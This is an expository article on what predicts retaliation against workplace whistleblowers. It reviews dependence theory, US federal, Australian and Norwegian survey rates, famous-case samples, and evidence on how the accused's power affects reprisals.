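# Predictors of retaliation against whistleblowers

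## What retaliation is and why some reports provoke it

Whistleblowing is the reporting of an organization's wrongdoing by one of its own members. Retaliation is harm that the organization, or people in it, do to that member because of the report. Researchers have studied both since the early 1980s, mostly by surveying American employees. Their findings are most useful to people who need to know what will happen to a particular person who reports, such as a lawyer advising a client or someone drafting a law or treaty that relies on insiders to come forward. The research cannot predict this with certainty, but it provides rates of retaliation among comparable whistleblowers and a set of predictors, which are features of a case associated with more retaliation, or harsher retaliation, whether or not they cause it.

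Most studies use the definition that the American management scholars Near and Miceli gave in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985). In their account, a whistleblower is someone who belongs or once belonged to an organization and who reports "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" that the employer controls to anyone who might be able to do something about them. This covers more people than the popular image of a whistleblower does, including auditors whose job is to report faults and people who have already resigned. It also covers people who report only inside the organization, although other scholars of the time reserved the word for those who went outside. It excludes employees who merely dislike a legitimate policy and suggest a better one, and anyone with the authority to stop the wrongdoing themselves. A whistleblower has to get somebody more powerful to act, and much of the theory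 of retaliation starts from that weakness.

An act counts as retaliation only if it is linked to the report. *Understanding and responding to victimisation of whistleblowers* (Dussuyer, Smith and colleagues, 2018), an Australian interview study, includes acts and omissions aimed at whistleblowers or their families, provided that they respond to the disclosure and not to some other conduct. Under the United Nations definition, quoted in the review *Whistleblowing as an anti-corruption strategy in health and pharmaceutical organizations*, the action must aim at "punishing, intimidating or injuring" the person. That purpose is hard to establish, because a manager who writes a bad appraisal a month after a report can say that the work was bad.

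Some harm to whistleblowers is unintended. Wim Vandekerckhove, a business ethicist writing for the National Guardian's Office (2020), an English body that supports health workers who speak up, uses "detriment" to cover both this harm and retaliation. His example is an online reporting channel that sends an automatic acknowledgement, then nothing for months, then a notice that the case is closed. The reporter may have had a miserable few months even though nobody meant to hurt them. Researchers cannot always separate retaliation from unintended harm in surveys, because they usually ask only the whistleblower what happened and why.

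Reprisals can also be formal or informal. A formal reprisal is an official act such as demotion, suspension, discipline, dismissal or prosecution. An informal reprisal is ostracism, harassment, close monitoring or other harm without an official act. The people whom Dussuyer and colleagues interviewed most often described informal reprisals, such as bullying, isolation, exclusion from meetings and derogatory remarks on social media. Some also faced disciplinary action or had to defend themselves against counter-allegations. Unlike formal reprisals, informal ones often leave no document that a lawyer can challenge, and several officials who had handled disclosures told the Australian researchers that they often did not know how colleagues and managers had treated the reporter afterwards. An employee in *Weaponizing the Appraisal*, a 2026 study of a Saudi multinational, said that a formal complaint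 against a supervisor "transforms you into the identified problem", and that the stigma lasts whatever the complaint's outcome. An adviser who judges an employer's record by its personnel files will therefore underestimate retaliation.

### Likelihood, severity and the number of people involved

A "high risk" of retaliation can mean that the reporter is likely to face some retaliation, that the retaliation would do serious harm, or that many people would take part. The number taking part can range from one vindictive supervisor to a whole department.

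The risks of different kinds of retaliation can vary independently. A dismissal may need only one signature, while ostracism works only if most of the office joins in. A rule against dismissing whistleblowers might make the worst outcome rarer but do nothing to stop colleagues from shunning them. Someone with savings and another job offer may care little about dismissal and a great deal about prosecution. An adviser who has only a single figure for overall risk cannot tell such a client how likely prosecution is.

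Many studies nevertheless combine all forms of retaliation into one index by giving whistleblowers a list of possible reprisals and counting the ones they tick. *What Happens After Whistleblowing?* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 34 studies, found instruments that ranged from a list of 24 forms of retaliation to a single yes-or-no question. Suppose one reporter ticks four items: colleagues snub her, her supervisor watches her closely, someone spreads a rumour, and nobody invites her to the weekly meeting. Another ticks only dismissal. The first reporter scores 4 and the second scores 1. The score may even fall as retaliation gets worse, because someone fired in the first week can no longer be left out of meetings.

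Weighting the items would help, but nobody knows the right weights. The National Guardian's Office article reports no consensus among researchers on whether ostracism by colleagues is worse than losing one's job, or by how much. Whistleblowers who suffer any reprisal tend to suffer several kinds together, so a high count probably does indicate a bad case on average. But a count mixes severity with the number of people involved, and it does not show a client's chance of losing a job. When a study finds that some feature is associated with "more retaliation", it is worth checking what the researchers counted.

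### Power and dependence

Early work such as Weinstein's *Bureaucratic Opposition* (1977) treated whistleblowing as resistance to authority inside organizations. Near and Miceli accepted that a report challenges authority, but they wanted a theory that would predict when leaders retaliate. They based it mainly on the sociologist Richard Emerson's definition of power as the reverse of dependence. Under this definition, A has power over B to the extent that B needs what A controls and cannot easily get it elsewhere.

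An employee needs a salary and a career, especially when other jobs are scarce. The organization needs the employee's skill and knowledge, but it can usually find a replacement. Large organizations can do this more easily because they can hand the work to somebody else, so Near and Miceli expected them to retaliate more than small ones. An employee whom the organization cannot replace can leave and take that knowledge along, and outsiders are more likely to believe such an employee.

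Leaders must then decide whether to halt the practice and whether to punish the person who reported it. Whether they halt it depends on what the organization gains from the practice and whether it can get that another way. Near and Miceli's example is a multinational that can open sales offices in a foreign country only by bribing local officials. If it finds no lawful substitute, its leaders will resist change. They also have a strong reason to silence a whistleblower whose report threatens something vital to the organization. This reasoning leads to the theory's two central propositions, that retaliation is more likely when the organization depends little on the whistleblower, and more likely when it depends heavily on the wrongdoing.

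Instead of retaliating, leaders can correct the wrong and reward the reporter, or buy the reporter's compliance. A report can also reveal that continuing a practice that looked indispensable would be more expensive than stopping it. For example, a company that learns from an internal report that its product injures people may stop production because it fears lawsuits once the public finds out.

Three predictions follow, though only one of them is close to anything Near and Miceli wrote down.

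**Powerful wrongdoers.** *Organizational Dissidence* has no proposition about the accused's power. But if leaders protect the practices an organization depends on, they should also protect the people it depends on. A star salesman or chief engineer is harder to replace than the junior clerk who reports them. *Examining Whistleblowing Intention* similarly compares the observer's dependence on the organization with the offender's. A powerful wrongdoer may also control the reporter's appraisals and assignments, and can retaliate without anyone's approval. The theory therefore predicts more retaliation as the accused's power rises relative to the reporter's.

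**Systemic or sanctioned wrongs.** Systemic wrongdoing is part of how the organization regularly works, and sanctioned wrongdoing is what its leaders ordered, approved or knowingly allowed. Leaders can dismiss one employee who pads an expense claim and carry on, but if the firm routinely pads its clients' bills, stopping means giving up revenue. The proposition about dependence on wrongdoing describes this situation. Leaders who sanctioned the wrongdoing have a further motive to retaliate, because the report accuses the same people who decide whether to punish the reporter.

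An **external report** goes to someone outside the organization, such as a regulator or a journalist. Leaders lose control of the matter and face harm they could have avoided by settling it quietly, so an external report should provoke more anger and retaliation than an internal one. This is the least secure of the predictions, because the theory also gives a reason to doubt it. Near and Miceli note that going public may bring the reporter protection and financial support, which makes the reporter less dependent on the employer. Punishment may also keep a secret from getting out, but once it is out, punishment can only discredit the reporter or warn others.

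The theory's first test did not clearly support it. Parmerlee, Near and Jensen (1982), in *Correlates of Whistle-Blowers' Perceptions of Organizational Retaliation*, surveyed people who had filed complaints of employment discrimination and found that organizations retaliated more against those they valued for age, experience or education. Near and Miceli called the study's measures of dependence crude and its results mixed. Another explanation is that an organization has more to lose by punishing a valued employee, but that employee is also easier to believe, which makes the report more dangerous. Being hard to replace may therefore both deter and provoke retaliation, and the theory does not predict which effect is stronger.

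The dependence theory also does little to explain why colleagues who gain nothing from the wrongdoing join in the punishment. Sumanth, Mayer and Kay (2011), in *Why good guys finish last*, build on power and dependence but add psychology. People can convince themselves that a wrong isn't wrong, and they tend to defend a group or system they belong to when somebody threatens it. These tendencies explain ostracism better than a calculation about which staff are replaceable. I expect the dependence theory to predict dismissals better than informal reprisals by peers.

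### How retaliation unfolds

Retaliation usually builds up over time. *Intimidation Rituals* (1974), by the psychologist Rory O'Day, describes four stages in which superiors wear down a subordinate who presses for reform. The first is nullification, in which superiors assure the reformer that the complaint rests on a misunderstanding, or hold an inquiry that finds nothing. If the reformer persists, they isolate the person from colleagues, information and resources. Next comes defamation, in which they attack the reformer's motives, competence or sanity so that possible sympathizers keep their distance. Finally, they expel the reformer, either by dismissal or by making life unpleasant enough to force a resignation.

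O'Day's account describes a pattern but gives no rates, so it doesn't show how many reporters reach each stage. Edirisinghe and colleagues later found a broadly similar progression, in which poor appraisals, criticism and reassignment tend to come early and job loss later. *Mental Heath as a Weapon* (2018) addresses defamation by examining how organizations use a whistleblower's mental health against them. It also objects to treating power simply as a resource that one side holds and the other lacks.

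Because of this sequence, an adviser needs to revise a forecast as events unfold. A reporter's outlook changes, for example, once her managers stop inviting her to meetings. According to the National Guardian's Office article, Australian regulatory guidance already recommends assessing the risk of retaliation early. The article favours doing so as soon as a report arrives.

### How to read a correlation

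Researchers often measure how strongly a predictor is related to retaliation with a correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. An *r* of 0 means the two have no linear relationship, and an *r* of 1 means they rise together in a perfect linear relationship.

Suppose 100 whistleblowers accused a powerful wrongdoer, 100 accused a weak one, and half of the 200 suffered retaliation. If *r* = 0.20, then 60 of those who accused a powerful wrongdoer suffered retaliation, compared with 40 of those who accused a weak one. Because the groups are equal in size and the overall rate is one half, *r* equals the gap between the two rates (0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20). The difference between a 60% risk and a 40% risk would matter to a client, even though statisticians, who also square *r*, would say that the predictor "explains" only 4% of the variation.

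The gap changes when the overall rate does. For a yes-or-no feature and a yes-or-no outcome,

gap = *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) / √(*q*(1 − *q*)),

where *p* is the overall rate of retaliation and *q* is the share of cases with the feature. Keep the groups equal but let only one whistleblower in five suffer retaliation, and *r* = 0.20 gives a gap of 0.20 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.16, or 28% against 12%. The difference in percentage points has shrunk, yet the risk in one group is now more than twice the risk in the other. None of this arithmetic applies directly when the outcome is a count of reprisals. A correlation of 0.20 with a count means that people with the feature tend to tick more boxes, and leaves open whether they are likelier to suffer any retaliation at all.

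A correlation also does not show what causes what. Of the 34 studies that Edirisinghe and colleagues reviewed, 30 were cross-sectional. They measured everything at one time, so they can seldom show whether a predictor came before the retaliation. The order matters a good deal for external reports. Near and Miceli cite case studies in which most corporate whistleblowers first reported internally and went outside only after they were rebuffed and punished. A survey of such people would find a correlation between external reports and retaliation, even though the retaliation came first.

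A third factor can also make a trait correlate with retaliation. In one of the reviewed studies, older whistleblowers reported more retaliation, and the reviewers suggest that older employees may have access to evidence of more serious wrongs. Age would then predict retaliation without provoking it. The same person also usually describes both the wrong and the retaliation, so someone who has suffered badly may remember the wrong as more serious than it seemed at the time.

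A forecast can be useful despite much of this uncertainty. If external reporters suffer more retaliation, a client who has already reported externally probably faces a higher risk, whatever the reason, provided that the client resembles the people in the studies. Advising a client to report internally for safety requires the further assumption that changing the channel changes the outcome. If earlier whistleblowers went outside because they had already been punished, a client who stays inside may meet the same punishment.

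## Finding a starting rate from comparable whistleblowers

Before weighing the details of a client's case, an adviser needs to know how often whistleblowers in a similar position suffer retaliation. Published estimates range from about 20% to more than 80%. Much of this spread comes from how researchers found whistleblowers and what they counted as retaliation, though differences between workplaces also contribute.

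### Surveys of US federal employees

The Merit Systems Protection Board, a US agency that hears federal employees' appeals and studies the civil service, has surveyed employees about reprisal since 1980. In December of that year it mailed a questionnaire to about 13,000 randomly chosen employees of 15 departments and agencies, and 8,592 replied. In *Whistleblowing and the Federal Employee* (1981), the Board wrote that it believed nobody had studied reprisal in a large random sample of employees before. Such a sample includes people who reported something and came to no harm, whom a study of known victims would miss.

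About 45% of the respondents had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year, and 70% of those had not reported it. Among "identified reporters", meaning those whose identity became known, about 20% said they had suffered or been threatened with reprisal. More than half said nothing had happened to them, and 11% had received credit from management.

In 1983 the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed the whole executive branch except bodies outside its remit, such as the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency, and 4,897 people replied. *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) reports a rate of 24% overall and 23% in the 14 agencies that took part both times. The increase from 20% means little because only 244 identified reporters from those agencies answered in 1983, which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

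The Board's 1992 survey drew 13,432 replies. It asked people whether, in the past year, management had punished them for making a report or threatened to do so. Among identified reporters, 37% said yes, up from 24% on the same question in 1983. Sampling error can't easily explain a jump of that size, and neither can weaker law, because Congress had strengthened protection in 1989, partly by lowering the burden of proof for employees who allege reprisal, according to the congressional auditors at GAO.

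In *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993), the Board attributed the increase to subtler reprisals. Among people who said they had faced reprisal, poor appraisals had become more common, while demotions, suspensions and transfers had become less common. The share of people who reported the wrongdoing they saw also rose, from 30% in 1983 to half in 1992, so the two groups of reporters may have differed.

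The rate had hardly changed by 2010, when more than 40,000 people in 24 departments and agencies responded and 36% of identified reporters said yes to the same question. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) also includes results from a checklist on which identified reporters marked what had happened to them. In 1992, 18.7% marked an actual reprisal and 12.2% a threat. In 2010, the figures were 21.6% and 13.3%. Even if nobody marked both, the totals are 31% and 35%, less than the share who said yes to the direct question in each year. An adviser whose client wants to know the chance of an actual reprisal, rather than a threat, should start nearer 22% than 36%.

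All these rates leave out reporters who stayed unidentified, because the Board assumed that nothing had happened to them. Their share of all reporters rose from 24% in 1980 to 39% in 1983, 44% in 1992 and 57.5% in 2010. Multiplying the identified share by the rate among identified reporters gives a rate for all reporters of about 15% in 1980 (0.76 × 0.20), 15% in 1983, 21% in 1992 and 15% in 2010 (0.425 × 0.362). By this estimate, a federal employee who reported wrongdoing faced about the same risk in 2010 as in 1980, but one who was identified faced nearly twice the risk. Whether a client can stay unidentified may therefore matter more to the choice of rate than the year of the survey.

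The Board's later figures show perceived reprisal for whistleblowing rising from 8.1% in 2010 to 14.3% in 2016, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Growing number of federal employees report an increase in discrimination*. These appear to be shares of all employees, most of whom had reported nothing, so they are not directly comparable with the 36%, but they suggest that the problem was growing again.

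### The Australian surveys

Whistling While They Work, a research project led from Griffith University, surveyed Australian public servants in 2006 and 2007. It approached 23,000 people in 118 agencies and 7,663 responded. That is a third, whereas the Board usually got replies from about two thirds. Queensland's Crime and Corruption Commission (2007) announced that 22% of whistleblowers in the survey said managers or co-workers had treated them badly. The other 78% said they were treated well or no differently from before.

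The project leader, A. J. Brown, wanted to study reports made in the public interest. The definition in Brown (2008), *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector*, follows Near and Miceli's but excludes purely personal grievances, such as a complaint about one's own dismissal. This exclusion can change the measured rate of mistreatment. *The mistreatment of whistleblowers* (2011), a critical blog post, reports that the share of whistleblowers who were mistreated rose to 30% when the researchers excluded personal grievances, and argues that people who embarrass an organization over public matters must fare worse still.

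A second survey, in 2017 and 2018, covered 17,778 people in 46 public, private and non-profit organizations in Australia and New Zealand. Of these people, 5,055 had reported wrongdoing. *Clean as a whistle* (Brown, 2019) reports that 81.6% of them experienced at least one informal repercussion, 48.8% experienced at least one formal repercussion, and 17.6% experienced none. *An overwhelming 81 per cent of whistleblowers face negative repercussions*, a Third Sector news article on the same project, adds that 42% were treated unfairly.

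An adviser could thus quote 42%, 49% or 82% from the same project. The 82% figure includes stress, and the questionnaire's wording covered stress from the wrongdoing itself as well as from reporting it. Someone who lost sleep over what she had found would count even if her colleagues treated her well. Retaliation means harm done because of the report, so 82% is not a retaliation rate, though it suggests that the client will probably have a hard time.

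The move from 22% to 42% also shouldn't be read as a trend, because the questions and the mix of employers changed. Brown considers the second sample "probably not representative" because most of the organizations already took an interest in whistleblowing, so reporters elsewhere may do worse. The second survey also complicates the blog post's argument about public matters. Outcomes were worst in cases that mixed a public-interest concern with a personal grievance. The reporter was mistreated in 54% of the mixed cases that managers and integrity staff described.

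### Famous cases

For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organization that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, and a fifth come from intelligence, a field the Board's 1983 survey left out. Beri and Baker usually spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, relying mainly on interviews and news reports. They found retaliation in 57–67% of cases, dismissal in 20–30% and death threats in 13–23%.

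Each range reflects missing information. Seventeen of the 30 whistleblowers are known to have suffered retaliation, and the sources are unclear about three more, so the rate is between 57% (17/30) and 67% (20/30). Likewise, six to nine were dismissed, and four to seven received death threats. The ranges don't account for sampling error, which matters in a sample this small. With it included, a conventional 95% interval would run from about 39% (the lower bound if 17 suffered retaliation) to about 81% (the upper bound if 20 did).

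A random draw also can't correct an unrepresentative list. Beri and Baker warn that theirs contains only famous cases in which the whistleblower's report succeeded, and they suspect that fame helps explain why just 13% of the whistleblowers sought anonymity. Fame probably distorts the retaliation rate too, because journalists are more likely to write about an engineer who sues after losing her job than an accountant whose manager thanks her and corrects the books.

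A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing and 200 of them suffer retaliation. If one in ten of those 200 becomes well known, but only one in fifty of the other 800 does, a list of famous whistleblowers would include 20 people who suffered retaliation and 16 who did not. The retaliation rate on the list would be 56%, although the true rate is 20%.

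This may or may not account for the whole gap between the federal surveys and the famous cases. At least 83% of the 30 whistleblowers eventually reported to someone outside the organization, and in 80% of cases the wrongdoing was ongoing rather than a single event. Such reports may actually provoke more retaliation. For a client with evidence of a national scandal, a starting rate of 57–67% might be about right.

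### How people get into a sample

Advice lines and support groups have a similar problem, since people tend to contact them when trouble has started or looks likely. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Women and Whistleblowing* (2025) describes the clients of an Australian advice service between August 2023 and June 2024. Two thirds of them were women, but this doesn't show that two thirds of Australian whistleblowers are women, and the Centre acknowledges the limits of its data. A retaliation rate among these clients would need the same caution, as do rates from callers to a British advice line and from the American sociologists Rothschild and Miethe, who sought out whistleblowers instead of randomly sampling one workforce.

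Court cases are an even worse source of rates, because everyone who sues over retaliation claims to have suffered it.

Workforce surveys err in the other direction, understating the risk, because the people with most to fear often keep quiet. A 2026 survey for the New Zealand Ombudsman found that only 37% of people who had witnessed serious wrongdoing at work made a protected disclosure, down from half in 2025. In the 14 agencies that the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed twice, 37% of those who stayed silent in 1983 cited the risk to themselves as a reason, up from 20% in 1980. Federal employees with 30 or more years of service, many of whom could retire, reported 42% of the time, while no group with shorter service exceeded 31%. If the people who report are partly those an employer can hurt least, their experience understates the risk to someone more exposed.

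| Type of sample | People counted | Rate | Probable error for an ordinary reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random workforce survey | Identified reporters, U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, 1980 | 20% reprisal or threat | Too low |
| Random workforce survey | Identified reporters, U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, 1983 | 24% reprisal or threat | Too low |
| Random workforce survey | Identified reporters, U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, 1992 | 37% reprisal or threat; 19% actual reprisal | Too low |
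| Random workforce survey | Identified reporters, U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010 | 36% reprisal or threat; 22% actual reprisal | Too low |
| Workforce survey in participating agencies | Australian public servants, Crime and Corruption Commission, 2006–07 | 22% bad treatment | Too low |
| Workforce survey in participating organizations | Australian and New Zealand reporters, Brown, 2017–18 | 49% formal repercussion; 82% informal repercussion | Unclear for formal harm; too high for informal, because it includes stress |
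| Advice line | People who sought advice, such as clients of the Human Rights Law Centre | No usable starting rate | Too high |
| Support group | People who sought support | No usable starting rate | Too high |
| Court cases | People who sued over retaliation | 100% allege it | Meaningless as a rate |
| Famous cases | 30 listed whistleblowers, Beri and Baker | 57–67% retaliation; 20–30% dismissal; 13–23% death threats | Too high |

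### Unverified reprisals and late ones

Nearly all the survey rates rely on whistleblowers' own accounts. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board conceded in 1981 that respondents' answers might contain "one-sided viewpoints, and self-serving recollections", though it still gave them substantial weight. Thirty years later, the Board gave reasons why employees might perceive more retaliation than the law would recognize. Their report may not be legally protected, they may count unpleasant but legal treatment such as shunning, or their managers may have explained an innocent decision badly. Surveys also miss some retaliation, because someone who never learns why she missed a promotion has no reason to report it as retaliation.

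One way to check whistleblowers' accounts is to compare them with those of managers. In the second Australian survey, managers and integrity staff scored the repercussions in cases that other people had reported, from 1 (none) to 5 (a great deal). Where the reporter's identity was widely known, they gave an average score of 2.9, compared with 2.6 from reporters in the same situation. The comparison is loose, because the managers were describing the most serious case they knew of and not the same cases as the reporters. Even so, the scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that whistleblowers mostly exaggerate.

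Courts confirm very little of this harm. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Cost of Courage* found that in the three decades since Australia's first whistleblower protection law, only one person had received court-ordered compensation under such laws. Most disputes end long before a judgment. Among federal employees who perceived reprisal or a threat of it in 2010, 26% took no action and 4% filed a case with the Board.

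A count of court findings would miss whistleblowers who settle. Sally McDow, head of compliance at an Australian energy company, told her superiors that other managers had asked her to falsify audit findings. She lost her job and sued for reprisal, and after 18 months the company settled at substantial cost.

The lack of a remedy also does not show that there was no harm. Griffith University's *Most deserving whistleblowers get no protection, new research shows* (2021) reports that, in an analysis of more than 1,300 cases, over half of the public-interest whistleblowers who suffered serious repercussions received no remedy. Clients often ask a separate question, whether they could prove retaliation and recover anything for it, and verified rates help answer that.

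Timing causes a different error, because the Board asked about the previous 12 months. If people report at an even pace through the year, the average reporter has had only six months to suffer reprisal when the questionnaire arrives. Dismissal tends to come late, as O'Day's stages suggest, and it removes the victim from the workforce that the Board samples. The Board found it odd that 8.9% of those who perceived reprisal or a threat in 2010 said their agency had fired them. They must have won their jobs back or found new federal ones.

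The second Australian survey partly avoids this problem, because a quarter of its reporters described what had happened at a previous employer. Beri and Baker could also look back over years, and this longer period, rather than the bias toward famous cases, may explain some of their higher dismissal rate.

### Choosing a rate

The best starting rate normally comes from the most recent survey that sampled a workforce like the client's, without selecting people for having suffered retaliation. The most relevant figure in that survey is for the question closest to the harm the client fears, limited to identified reporters if the client's name is likely to become known. Famous cases can serve as a rough upper limit, and are the better guide when the report is likely to make national news or when no survey covers the client's workplace, as with the intelligence agencies.

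Most whistleblowers in famous cases had already gone outside the organization, and most had reported continuing wrongs. An adviser who takes a starting rate from these cases, then raises it because the client has done the same, would count those features twice.

A contracts officer in a US federal department might plan to tell the department's inspector general, in her own name, that a colleague steers work to a friend's firm. She would want to know how likely she is to face retaliation, and how likely she is to lose her job.

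The 2010 federal survey gives a rate of 36% for reprisal or a threat of it, and about 3% for dismissal (8.9% of that 36%). Beri and Baker's cases give 57–67% for retaliation and 20–30% for dismissal. The choice of sample alone can nearly double her estimated risk of retaliation, and it multiplies her estimated risk of dismissal by at least six, before the adviser considers anything about the colleague or the department.

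The federal survey is the better match, since she works in the kind of organization it covered and nothing suggests that her case will become famous. Her adviser can tell her that roughly one in three identified reporters perceived a reprisal or a threat within the year, and about one in five perceived an actual reprisal. The 3% figure is a minimum because it leaves out nearly everyone whose dismissal lasted. The true figure is probably between 3% and the 20–30% from the famous cases. If she later takes evidence of a department-wide scheme to a national newspaper, the famous cases become the closer comparison.

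## Judging how powerful the wrongdoer is

The contracts officer's starting rate of about one in three averages together reports about junior clerks and division heads. The dependence theory predicts that her risk is higher if she accuses someone powerful. Most studies support this, but few show how much difference power makes, and some measure power so loosely that an adviser has to check what the researchers counted.

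### Where a wrongdoer's power comes from

Rank is the easiest measure of power to use, since researchers can record it with one survey question. Power depends on the gap between the wrongdoer's rank and the whistleblower's, because a captain is powerful relative to a sergeant but not to a colonel.

A wrongdoer's rank is only a partial guide to their control over the reporter's job. A project leader of her own grade may decide whether she has any work next month, even if a manager two grades up in another division may have no say over her. An adviser can ask who signed her last appraisal, who will sign the next one and who could block a transfer.

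A wrongdoer's value to the organization can protect them even if they supervise nobody, as with a surgeon who brings in much of a hospital's income. But Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis (2022), in *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing*, also raise the opposite possibility, that leaders act more readily against a prominent wrongdoer because a scandal would do more damage. The outcome probably depends on whether outsiders are likely to hear about the case.

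Finally, a wrongdoer may control whoever would investigate. An inquiry that finds nothing makes the reporter look like a troublemaker, so it matters who appoints the investigator and whom the investigator answers to. Organizations often neglect to check the investigator's independence. For *Whistleblowing in Norwegian working life 2018*, Trygstad and Ødegård (2019) surveyed managers, safety delegates and union representatives who had received reports. Fewer than half had questioned the impartiality of the people handling the case, and four in ten never looked into what happened to the whistleblower.

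### The military base study

Rehg, Miceli and colleagues (2008), in *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers*, tested ideas about power and gender on the staff of a large US military base. The four researchers included Near, co-author of the dependence theory. The base had 9,900 employees, two thirds of them civilians and the rest active-duty military, according to INFORMS, the society that publishes the journal. Of the 3,288 who replied, 37%, or about 1,200, had seen wrongdoing in the past year, including theft, waste, mismanagement, safety problems, sexual harassment and illegal discrimination. Only the witnesses who reported it could describe retaliation for doing so.

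The researchers used structural equation modeling to estimate simultaneously how possible causes affect retaliation and how retaliation affects its consequences. They modeled the severity of retaliation as the result of the reporter's low power, the seriousness of the wrong, the wrong's direct effect on the reporter, and a lack of support from other people. They treated the wrongdoer's power as part of seriousness instead of modeling it separately.

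| Possible cause of retaliation | Significant for men | Significant for women |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of support from others | Yes | Yes |
| Reporter's low power | Yes | No |
| Serious wrongdoing, including the wrongdoer's power | No | Yes |
| Direct effect of the wrong on the reporter | No | Yes |

Women also perceived more retaliation than men overall, and high rank did not protect them as it did men. Wharton Executive Education describes later research with similar findings. Retaliation was associated with a worse relationship with the supervisor for both sexes and, only among women, with a decision to report again through external channels.

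This is weaker evidence about powerful wrongdoers than it may seem. A petty theft by a general and an enormous one by a clerk could both count as serious, so the model cannot show which element of seriousness drew the retaliation. Later authors, including Batolas and colleagues, cite the study as showing that people who report high-ranking wrongdoers suffer more retaliation, but a combined measure can't establish that. Nor does the result for men prove that the wrongdoer's power has no effect on retaliation against them, because a real effect can fail to reach significance in a modest sample. The researchers wanted the study repeated in other organizations.

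The forms retaliation takes suggest why control over the job matters. Among people who reported retaliation, INFORMS lists poor appraisals (15%) and closer scrutiny by management (14%) as the most common forms, ahead of verbal harassment or intimidation (12%), snubs from co-workers (11%) and the withholding of information needed for the job (10%). Unlike a snub, a poor appraisal can come only from someone with authority over the reporter.

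### Studies that separate rank from seriousness

Cortina and Magley (2003) studied public-sector employees who spoke up about mistreatment by more or less powerful people. Batolas and colleagues list this study among those in which people who accused high-ranking wrongdoers were more likely to suffer retaliation. Unlike an accountant who finds a false invoice, however, employees who complain of their own mistreatment accuse someone who was already treating them badly, so some of the harm that follows the complaint may be the old mistreatment continuing.

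A Norwegian survey followed employees through 2005, 2007 and 2010. In its preliminary results, whistleblowers went on to suffer more bullying than other employees, but employees who had already been bullied were also more likely to become whistleblowers (Brita Bjørkelo, in Lewis and Vandekerckhove's *Selected papers from the International Whistleblowing Research Network conference in Oslo*, 2017). An adviser whose client accuses her own boss should therefore record when each hostile act happened, and count as retaliation only those that followed the report and were plausibly caused by it.

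*Does the Rank of the Perpetrator and Reporter Affect How Agencies Handle Workplace Aggression?* (Caillier, 2021) is the closest match to the contracts officer's case. It uses data from the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board to study non-physical aggression, such as intimidation, ostracism and undermining. Employees who reported a supervisor were more likely to face retaliation than those who reported a co-worker, and less likely to get the behavior stopped. Reporting a subordinate had no detectable effect on either outcome. The retaliation results also depended on whether the reporter was the target of the aggression, so they may not fully apply to someone who reports a wrong done to the taxpayer.

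The most useful study for judging the size of the effect concerns a much graver matter, sexual assault in the military. In *Perceived Retaliation Against Military Sexual Assault Victims*, Farris, Schell and colleagues (2021) analyzed a 2014 survey of the US armed forces to see which servicewomen perceived retaliation after an assault. They asked separately about professional retaliation, such as a lost promotion or a worse posting, and social retaliation, such as being blamed or ignored by co-workers. They also adjusted for whom the victim had told, so that differences in disclosure would not be mistaken for an effect of rank.

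The odds of professional retaliation were 1.7 times as high when the offender outranked the victim, and 1.8 times as high when the offender was in her chain of command. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 20% risk means odds of 0.25, and 1.7 times that is 0.425, or a risk of about 30%.

Neither feature significantly predicted social retaliation. Among women who experienced it, 68% named someone of similar or lower rank and 56% named someone who outranked them (some named both). This fits the earlier suspicion that the dependence theory predicts official punishment better than it predicts ostracism. A client should expect more risk to her career if she accuses a powerful person, but she has little assurance that her colleagues will treat her well even if the person is weak.

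### The Norwegian exception

Norwegian research is the main reason to doubt that power matters much. In *When whistle-blowing works* (2010), the political scientists Skivenes and Trygstad found little support for the power model, and traits such as education and length of service had no great effect on what happened to whistleblowers. Their later analysis of 6,000 employees, *Explaining whistle blowing processes in the Norwegian labour market* (2015), also found that individual power resources had little impact, although a person's position and the workplace's institutions did matter.

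Education and length of service, however, measure the reporter's power. Norwegian and American findings agree on the power of the accused. Trygstad, Ødegård and Svarstad, in another chapter of Lewis and Vandekerckhove, write that a 2016 survey confirmed the finding of both earlier articles that when a manager is responsible for the wrong, the report is less likely to work and the reporter is more likely to face retaliation.

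That survey also has weaknesses. Of its 3,155 respondents, 442 had seen wrongdoing and 53% of those had reported it, which leaves roughly 234 whistleblowers. The regression then excluded those who had met with no reaction and compared those who received mixed or negative reactions with those who received only positive ones. It shows that whistleblowers who accuse managers are less likely to receive only positive reactions, but not that managers punish them. The chapter reports the result's statistical significance but not its size.

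Norway does have a lower overall rate of retaliation. Surveys there found that 12% of whistleblowers suffered sanctions in 2006 and 13% in 2010. In the United States, 36% of federal employees identified as having reported wrongdoing perceived a reprisal or threat in 2010. The survey questions differ, but a gap that wide probably reflects some real difference.

One explanation is institutional. Norway has strong unions, and its workplaces have had elected safety representatives since 1956. Since 2007 the law has presumed retaliation where there is reason to suspect it, unless the employer shows otherwise. Trygstad and her co-authors describe union representatives as a safety net and written procedures as a way to make the handling of a report less arbitrary. These institutions may well explain a low level of retaliation, but they cannot explain why the rate rose to 25% in 2016, since union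 membership stayed high and stable and more workplaces adopted procedures. Trygstad and Ødegård found that the rate was 19% in 2018, and Fagbladet's *En av fem varslere opplever å bli straffet* (2025) again puts it at one in five. Trygstad and Ødegård suggest that whistleblowers may now raise more serious matters that threaten powerful leaders, or that the climate for criticism has worsened. Either explanation would be consistent with the power model.

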